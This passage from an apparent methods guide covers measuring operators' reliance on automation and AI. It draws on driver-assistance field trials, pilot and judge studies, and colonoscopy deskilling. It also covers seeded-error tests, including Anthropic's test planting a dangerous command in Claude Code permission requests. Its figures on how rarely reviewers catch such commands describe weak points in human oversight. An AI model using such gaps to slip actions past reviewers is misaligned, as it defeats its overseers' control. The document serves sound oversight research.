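The January group's results would look the same under both explanations, so only the April group can distinguish between them. But the comparison assumes that the two groups are alike. Early adopters often volunteer because they like new technology, while later ones may start because a manager told them to. If the April group were simply less careful, they could begin at 60% and reach 80% through experience, which would look the same as the effect of workload. More data of the same kind won't solve this problem, because an operator's experience is always today's date minus the starting date. An organisation that introduces a system in stages can avoid it by assigning starting dates at random.

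Dropout can reverse a result. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, and 15 of the original 20 operators still answer the questionnaire after six months. On average they expect 97 right outputs in 100, so they overtrust the system by two points. If the five who left would have said 80, the average for all 20 would be about 93, and the team as a whole would undertrust the system. A mixed-effects model can use the earlier answers of people who leave, and it works well if those answers predict who leaves and how they would have answered later. It can't correct for someone who lost trust last week and quit before the next questionnaire. The evaluator should therefore ask people the same question as they leave, and check how low the missing answers would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

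Operators can also stay in a study but stop using the system, which happened when researchers lent people cars.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with such a system, Pilot Assist, and recorded all their trips. Compared with driving unaided, the drivers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving unaided.

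*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A consists of updated data from the original ten drivers, so only the other 19 drivers' data provide a new test of the earlier result. The table shows the share of highway time drivers spent on activities such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls.

| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
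|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. But group B's later figure comes from only about 36 minutes of driving by all ten people combined, about nine of them distracted. The odds of distraction rose 4.4-fold in group B, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to almost 16. The odds rose 3.3-fold in group A, with an interval that just includes no change. Group A's increases in hands-off driving and in activities such as eating were statistically significant.

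The cautious drivers may also have stopped using the system. All three groups used automation less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried Pilot Assist carefully, judged it and stopped using it. If the drivers who kept using it were already more easily distracted, the group's percentage would rise even if no driver's behavior changed. With so few minutes per driver, it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from this.

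Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, and this share did not change significantly. Group C differed from the other groups in several ways. A software update before group B took part had made the automated steering drop out less often, and a second update before group C had made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers had also changed whom they recruited, and their training for group C stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The IIHS summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), quotes Reagan as unable to say for sure that the software caused the differences.

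Experience with the system may partly explain the puzzle. Group C's drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each in the first fortnight, while drivers in groups A and B averaged about 15 minutes each over the whole month. If drivers relax after their first half hour with the system, group C's drivers would have relaxed within days, and comparing fortnights would miss the change.

The IIHS summary also states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that was true only in the second fortnight. Over the whole month, weighted by hours driven, group A's distraction rate was about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without automation, and group B's rates were about 11% and 12%.

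Neither analysis measured how often Pilot Assist failed, so they show that drivers' behaviour changed, but not that their trust was miscalibrated. According to Volvo's manual, the driver is responsible at all times, and someone who is eating or using a phone for a third of the journey is probably not supervising as Volvo intended. Judging whether that is too little checking for the system's error rate would require a count of steering failures on the same roads. Drivers also choose when to eat, and may do so where the system works best.

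Other researchers, whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, retested drivers on the same routes after they had used partial automation for six weeks. The drivers' workload with the system had fallen on the simpler motorway but not on the more complex one. Using the same routes both times removes the drivers' choice of where to use the system, but also makes the drive less like ordinary use.

### Learning the timing of Tesla's reminders

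Tesla's Autopilot, another partial automation system, reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. If a driver didn't respond to the first flashing message, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

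| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

First-stage reminders became 26% more common, and escalated reminders became 64% less common. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine percentage points between week 1 and week 4, and the share they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

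Drivers became faster at ending the reminders, but those whose hands were off the wheel didn't put them back any faster. The sensor detected turning force, not touch, so many reminders began while a hand was already on the wheel, and the hands-off measure excludes these. Drivers could also end a reminder with a button or a knee. They may have become quicker at ending reminders without becoming quicker to take control. An evaluator who measured only how long reminders lasted would have reported that drivers were becoming more attentive.

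The model gave each driver a different starting level but assumed the same trend for all of them. Drivers varied greatly, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they can't say how attentive drivers were during the rest of each trip. They also couldn't separate getting used to Autopilot from getting used to an unfamiliar car.

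Tesla updated the cars' software repeatedly, and the study lists 12 versions, numbered from early 2021 to mid-2022. The researchers did not examine the updates' effects. But drivers borrowed the cars at different times, so a single update would have reached some in their first week and others in their last. This makes the updates a less likely, though still possible, cause of the shared four-week pattern.

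Mueller and colleagues did not measure Autopilot's reliability either. Their results are strongest as evidence about the reminders. Drivers learned within about a week how the car responded when they took their hands off the wheel, which is different from learning how often Autopilot makes mistakes. Similarly, if office software asks reviewers to confirm that they have read a document, a rising number of confirmations might mean only that the reviewers have learned where to click.

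### F-16 pilots and a system that rarely acts

Some automation acts so rarely that operators have little chance to judge it. The US Air Force added the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in September 2014. When the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it briefly takes control and flies the aircraft to safety. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year study of pilots' trust in the system, with visits to air bases and a large survey.

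*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year. The researchers interviewed pilots about how their opinions had formed and changed, and concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots remained healthily sceptical, blamed faults on hardware and based their trust partly on the lives the system had saved.

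"Appropriately" here is a judgement based on interviews, not on a comparison with an error rate. Saves are good evidence that the system can work, but they don't show how often it would fail. By the rule in the second section, even ten successful recoveries in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Blaming hardware could be a sign of well-directed trust if a sensor on one aircraft really was faulty, but it could also lead pilots to discount evidence against the system. Maintenance records could show which explanation is right if someone linked each reported fault to its cause.

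Interviews about the past also depend on memory. A pilot who trusts the system today may remember trusting it sooner than they did. But the interviews revealed things that a fixed questionnaire might have left out. Pilots said that activations did not harm reputations, and the researchers learned that a display cue signaling an upcoming activation might change how pilots fly. Interviews therefore work well at the start of a long study, when the evaluator is still deciding what to measure every month.

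### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

Programmers who use AI agents get far more chances to judge them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

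Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. More interruptions count against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped watching.

The same figures could arise even if no user's behavior changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20% of newcomers are heavy users who approve automatically in 40% of sessions from the first day, while the other 80% do so in 15%. The average for newcomers is then 20%. By 750 sessions, only the heavy users remain, and the average is 40%. Anthropic could check for this by plotting the first 50 sessions of the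 people who later reached 750.

Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Because manual approval is the default, part of the rise may come from users eventually changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more intervention. Not all interruptions were corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

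Without an error rate, nobody can tell whether interrupting 9% of turns is a lot. If 20% of turns contained a mistake worth stopping, users would catch fewer than half of those mistakes at best, but if only 5% of turns did, they could be catching all of them.

Anthropic measured something close to Claude Code's reliability in use by its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people intervening less because the system had improved. But Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded, so the measure of success is not independent of the system.

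A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows that the work was changing too. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%, and success rates increased. The data cover about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so they show changes in overall use more than changes in individual users.

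In the same data, sessions where the user seemed expert at the task succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as sessions with novices. An agent's reliability can therefore depend on who is using it. If long-standing users give better instructions, they have reason to approve more actions automatically than newcomers, and an evaluator who judged both groups against one overall success rate would wrongly call some long-standing users over-reliant.

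### Judges who returned to old habits

Operators can also come to follow a system less over time. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in pretrial release decisions. By default, a defendant with a low or moderate risk score should go free without paying bail, but judges can overrule this. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time, but some of the defendants affected still went free by paying bail.

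The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the Kentucky reform changed how judges set bail at first, but that the effect faded as they returned to their earlier habits. Comparing decisions from before the law with those from the first few months after it would have overstated the scores' lasting effect, and a comparison made years later would not have shown that judges had ever used the scores more.

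An override is under-reliance only if the recommendation was right. The default combines a prediction with a policy about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge can believe the score but reject the policy. The predictions are also hard to check because of the gap in bail outcomes described in the second section. Judges learn from the same one-sided record. They hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a detained one who would have caused no trouble. Experience could therefore make them more cautious even if the scores were accurate.

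### Justified learning, a better system or lost skill

Reliance can rise for good reasons. Operators may discover that they were checking more than necessary, or the system may improve. Reliance can also rise because operators are losing the skill they need to notice errors. Three measurements over the same period help separate these explanations from a drift into over-reliance.

| Explanation for rising reliance | System's reliability | Operators' unaided accuracy | Weighted cost of mistakes |
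|---|---|---|---|
| Justified learning | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| A better system | Rises | Steady | Falls |
| Lost skill | Steady | Falls | Usually rises |
| Drift into over-reliance | Steady | Steady | Rises |

In the hypothetical example, neither the system's reliability nor the operators' unaided accuracy changed, so the change in reliance was either justified learning or drift. If accepting an error and overriding needlessly are equally harmful, the total harm fell, and the operators had learned something useful. If accepting an error is five times as harmful, the total harm rose, and they had drifted. An organisation can't interpret a change in reliance until it has decided how harmful each kind of mistake is, and it should decide before it sees the data.

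Evidence for lost skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

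The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so one or two people are unlikely to have caused it. But the study had no comparison group that never received AI, and the review notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have contributed. The detection rate also doesn't measure errors, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would fall without any loss of skill.

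Other research suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial that measures how often doctors with different levels of experience find at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Including several levels of experience is important because a beginner who always has AI may never acquire a skill that an expert loses only slowly.

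The Polish study did not measure what doctors believed about the AI or how often they followed its mistakes, so it does not show that they trusted it too much. A doctor could know exactly how reliable the AI is and still become worse at searching without it. The main lesson for evaluators is to measure unaided performance separately, because an operator who can no longer recognise an error won't catch it, however sceptical they are.

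Operators could record a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer in a random one case in 20, as the third section suggested. With 2,000 cases a month, that gives 100 unaided answers. If 89% are right at first, only a fall of about ten points would be detectable between two months. Combining three months on each side would make a fall of five or six points detectable, which is about the size of the Polish decline. First judgements may still misrepresent an operator's skill, because someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming may not try as hard. Where it is safe, the evaluator can also have operators complete a few whole cases without the system, chosen at random so that they are no easier than the rest.

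## Testing whether operators still catch errors after a long run without any

An operator who can still recognise an error will miss it if they have stopped looking. Unaided cases measure whether an operator can recognise errors, but not whether they still check for them after 1,000 error-free outputs in a row.

When errors are rare, decision logs can't show whether operators still catch them either. In the first section's example, the system is right 999 times in 1,000 and an operator sees one error a month. At that rate, estimating one operator's catch rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 errors, or eight years of work. A team of 20 would see 100 errors in five months, but the evaluator would have to find them among 100,000 cases. A random sample of 200 accepted cases, which was large enough to be useful when the system was wrong 5% of the time, would usually contain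 no errors.

If the system makes no errors for three months, evaluators can't tell from the log whether operators would still catch one. They can test this by seeding an error, because they then know the right answer in advance and choose when the error appears.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Psychologists were planting failures in automated systems by the early 1990s. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute flight simulation sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The automation missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

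A year earlier, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had described the design in detail, with results from 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for one group and nine (56.25%) for another. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. If neither the automation nor the participant caught a malfunction, it corrected itself after ten seconds, so the participant might never know they had missed it.

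People with constant automation caught about as many of its failures as people with varying automation in the first ten minutes, but significantly fewer in every later block. The varying group was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The 1993 paper also found that people were substantially worse at catching failures with constant automation after about 20 minutes.

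The researchers had expected this, because people may form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. They were more surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group, even though people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes had plenty of evidence that it was poor. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two levels.

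For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the monitoring automation. The constant group began to catch more malfunctions, but never as many as the varying group. Both groups steered and managed fuel equally well throughout, which suggests the constant group could have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting its other work.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. This is probably because people who are also steering must choose when to check the gauges, and they check less often if they expect the automation to cope. People who are only monitoring can watch the gauges all the time, whatever they expect. An evaluator who tests operators with no other work to do will therefore probably overestimate their catch rate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*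 adds that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not cure it.

These participants still had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes, far more than most operators see. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Molloy and Parasuraman, used only one failure in a half-hour session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple vigilance task. In the group doing all three tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This group was also worse at noticing it than people who monitored the engine without automation.

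Performance declined in the same way in the group with the simple vigilance task, so time and monotony, rather than a change in trust, may explain part of the decline. People who only monitored the engine display did equally well early and late. The display may have been complex enough to hold their attention, and nothing else competed for it.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems with reliability closer to that of real equipment. Participants flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays, and the study also tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when displays were more demanding. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring declined.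 Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation with the same design, found that people who reported more trust monitored less well overall. Stated trust may therefore help predict who will miss a failure, even though it did not predict how much the army aviators in the third section used their automation.

Three sessions are still very different from months at work. The participants were also told to catch failures, whereas at work it is sometimes sensible to check less. If a proper check takes one minute and the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, operators who check everything spend almost 17 hours for each error they catch. That is too long to spend finding a misspelt street name, but not a missed tumour. Missing a seeded error shows that the operator's checking failed. Whether the operator was complacent depends on how much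 checking was warranted, given how often the system is wrong and how much harm an error would do.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare things without automation. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it too. Their targets are often rarer than those in the experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America.

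The effect has several causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a shift in the criterion, which is the cut-off for reporting a target in signal detection theory. As targets become rare, people become less willing to report one, so they make fewer false alarms but find fewer targets. They decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who nearly always answer "absent" may start to give that answer too quickly. Someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day could easily develop the same habit. An undo button might help operators reverse a hasty click, but it wouldn't help them catch an error they never looked at.

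Researchers have struggled to reduce the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms.

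If the low-prevalence effect carries over to reviewing AI output, operators will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves and errors become rarer. Suppose an update cuts errors from 50 to 10 in 1,000, and operators go from missing 10% of them to missing 30%. The number of errors that get through falls from five to three, a 40% drop, even though the system makes 80% fewer errors.

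### A dangerous command among routine ones

A large recent test planted an error in the work of people supervising an AI agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't accept everything, though some of those rejections may reflect a difference in taste and not an error.

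To find out whether people would stop a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it had no effect. The vendor recorded that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. With this many testers, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way.

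Each tester saw one dangerous command, so no earlier planted error could have put them on their guard. But one answer per person can't show how testers differ. One tester in seven may read every request while the others read none, or everyone may read about one request in seven. An organisation would retrain particular people in the first case and redesign the approval screen in the second.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. To interpret these rates, an evaluator also needs to know how often the testers refused safe commands. In real work, users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, measured by *d*′, would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. After 50 requests, they would have been only slightly more likely to refuse a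 dangerous command than a safe one. But the 3% comes from other people doing their own work, so the testers may have refused safe commands more or less often.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like growing complacency, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the start, like the Claude Code users with 750 sessions in the previous section. If careful testers work slowly, few of them would get that far. The tasks in long sessions may also have differed. Giving every tester a session of the same length and placing the dangerous command at random would show whether complacency caused the fall.

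*Screener Performance in Remote Versus Local Cabin Baggage Screening* (Latscha, 2024) found that airport security officers detected fewer threats the longer they worked, especially when the task load was high. But the decline was relatively small, and the differences between officers were much larger.

The test environment could have biased the overall rate in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtler ones more often.

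Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace manual approval by default for many customers. The company was comparing people with its own product, so it had an interest in a low figure for human review. That doesn't make the count wrong, but another organisation should repeat the test with different tasks and commands before anyone treats 13.6% as typical.

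The figure also doesn't cover commands that people never see. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. A test of how people answer requests can't measure the risk in those sessions, so an evaluator should also report what share of the system's actions reach a person.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for more than 20 years. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for bombs, guns and knives, which are extremely rare. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, put the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags.

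The software chooses the threat and its position at random. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If so, the screener inspects the same image again with the fictional threat removed. If not, colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives. A message also appears if the screener fails to spot a fictional threat in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The system records the *hit rate*, the share of fictional threats that the screener detects. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

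Screeners see different threats in different bags, so a high score may partly be luck. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether the screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between screeners. Psychologists call this share *reliability*, but "consistency" avoids confusion with how often a system is right. At a consistency of 0.7, 70% of the variation reflects real differences and 30% is chance.

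Consistency increases with the number of images according to a standard formula:

new consistency = *k* × old consistency ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old consistency]

Here *k* is the new number of images divided by the old number. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a consistency of 0.7. Doubling the number of images would raise the consistency to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

| Consistency | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, eighth half-year | Average over eight half-years |
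|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

A consistency of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. A consistency of 0.9 would require 728 fictional threats per screener, and no screener saw that many in the last half-year.

More images were needed because the average hit rate had risen above 90%. When nearly all screeners score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and chance accounts for more of them. The hit rate may have risen because the screeners got better at the job or because they learned to recognise the stored threats, and the data could not show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

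A score can rank people consistently and still be imprecise. A screener who detects 80 of 100 fictional threats has a hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. An office worker who reviews 50 cases a day, one of them with a seeded error, would need 100 working days to see 100 seeded errors. A team of 20 would see that many in a week, so the evaluator can measure a team's catch rate much sooner than any one person's.

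A screener may also have a high hit rate just because they flag a lot of bags. In the cabin-baggage study by Hofer and Schwaninger, individual screeners raised an alarm on 0% to 19% of bags without a fictional threat. Some of those alarms were probably justified, since passengers sometimes carry forbidden items.

Hold-baggage screeners often can't see the passengers, so the system can show them images of whole fictional bags. Half of the fictional bags in Hofer and Schwaninger's hold-baggage study were harmless, which allowed them to measure false alarms properly. The hold-baggage scores were also much more consistent than the cabin-baggage scores. Chance affected them less because the threats were harder to detect and each always appeared in the same position in the same bag.

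### Checking that planted threats look real

If screeners can recognise a planted image by its flaws, their scores will be too high. They may also start searching for the flaws instead of for threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) first asked nine screeners what gave planted images away. Some described threats that seemed to pass through solid objects or lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Others described threats in places too obvious for a terrorist to choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

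Another 51 screeners rated 600 planted images for these flaws, with at least 12 ratings per image. They judged 34% of the images to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with the threat in a bag.

To measure how much the flaws inflate scores, which ratings alone can't show, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that, without the odd angles, the airport's screeners would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The flaws were common but made little difference to the average score, and projecting threats onto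 moderately complex bags would remove many of these flaws.

The best check is whether people who catch planted threats also catch real ones. In covert tests, airports send people through security with real forbidden items in their luggage. Buser and colleagues compared the results of almost 1,200 such tests with the same screeners' hit rates on planted threats. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats. Hit rates on planted threats were therefore good for telling strong screeners from weak ones but overstated how many real threats they would find.

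Planting threats can also make operators more likely to dismiss real ones. If nearly every threat a screener sees is fictional, they may conclude that a suspicious bag is safe as soon as the system reports that it didn't plant anything in it. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to continue covert tests. A reviewer of AI output could similarly come to treat every strange answer as a test, and dismiss a real error.

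### Running a test at work

An evaluator can adapt these methods to other AI systems.

1. Collect real errors that the system or an earlier version has made, from audits of accepted cases as well as from overrides. Errors that operators have already caught are probably easier than average. Include the kinds that would do the most harm, even if they are rare.
2. Have experts confirm that each planted output is wrong. Then mix the planted outputs with real ones and ask experienced operators to pick out the planted ones. Replace any that they recognise by something other than the error, such as an odd date or a different writing style.
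3. Prepare some correct outputs in the same way. If operators reject these more often than ordinary correct outputs, they are reacting to signs of planting. If they reject more correct outputs of every kind, they have become more suspicious in general.
4. Make sure that accepting a planted error can't hurt anyone. The software should intercept the decision, show the operator the real output and ask for a new decision. It should also mark planted cases in the log so that they don't distort the system's own error rate.
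5. Tell operators in advance that the organisation sometimes plants errors, but not when. Choose at random who sees each one and when, and place them in ordinary work with its usual interruptions.
6. Record whether the operator caught the error, how long they took and which evidence they opened. An operator who opened the right file and still accepted the error needs different help from one who never opened it.

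To test the effect of a long run without errors, the evaluator randomly assigns half of the operators to see their first planted error in week 1 and the other half to see theirs in week 13. If 60% of the first half catch it but only 40% of the second half do, catch rates fell over the 12 weeks. With 100 operators in each half, a difference that large would be convincing, but with 20 in each it could easily be chance. The system should stay the same throughout, and the evaluator should audit a sample of cases to check whether it made few errors during those weeks.

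Dropout can distort this comparison as it does questionnaire results. The evaluator should report how many operators assigned to week 13 left before then, and check whether the result would hold if all those who left had missed the error or all had caught it.

In some work, even a brief false output could do harm, as with the child-welfare scores in the third section. A doctor, for example, might act on a planted finding before the software can correct it. In such cases, the evaluator can instead test operators on past cases in a separate session, kept as close to ordinary work as possible, with the same time pressure and competing tasks. Operators will know they are being tested, so the catch rate is a better measure of how well they can catch errors than of how well they usually do.

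### When the test makes operators more careful

Planting errors to measure how many operators catch has a serious flaw, because it makes errors less rare. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the evaluator plants an error in 2% of cases, operators meet 21 errors per 1,000 cases instead of one. The low-prevalence effect should then weaken, and operators may catch more errors than they would without the test. Airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert in this way, so a programme can be a good safeguard and still give a misleading measure of how operators would perform without it.

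Medical studies often change the mix of cases far more. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, more than 100 times the usual share in screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that adding cancers may make readers more vigilant, and that its rates of corrected errors are not estimates for ordinary screening. Comparisons within the study remain valid because the mix of cases was the same under every condition. Likewise, if an evaluator keeps the planting rate constant and replaces errors that operators have seen with new ones of similar difficulty, a falling catch rate is still informative even if every monthly figure is too high.

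The simplest remedy is to give each operator only one planted error, as Anthropic did. Operators then can't become more careful from having found an earlier one, though being told that errors may appear can still have that effect. A small team doesn't have enough people for this, but it can plant several errors per person and report the first separately from the rest. If operators catch 40% of first errors and 70% of later ones, the 40% is probably closer to their catch rate in ordinary work.

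Researchers could also plant errors at different rates in randomly chosen groups of operators. Suppose operators catch 75% of planted errors when 4% of cases contain one, 65% when 1% do and 55% when 0.25% do. The catch rate falls by ten percentage points each time planted errors become four times rarer. If this pattern continued down to a real error rate of 0.1%, operators would catch a little under 50%. The pattern might not continue, but the falling figures at least show that 75% is too optimistic for real errors.

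An organisation can also keep planting errors permanently, so that the extra vigilance it prompts becomes part of ordinary work. The measured catch rate then applies to operators' normal working conditions, but only while the planting continues. Planting errors takes up operators' time and may lead them to reject more correct outputs. It also may not be the best safeguard. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

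Feedback after each planted error creates a similar conflict between training and measuring. Screeners learn at once what they missed, which helps them improve but also changes how they approach the next bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier experiments to examine how feedback shifts people's criterion for reporting a target. An evaluator who mainly wants a measurement can withhold the results until the test period ends, as long as the software corrects every planted error immediately.

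Rewards and penalties are likely to distort the results further. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates, which gives screeners a reason to flag more bags or learn what planted images look like. Reporting results by team reduces the pressure on individuals, and the evaluator can still use individual results privately to decide who needs training.

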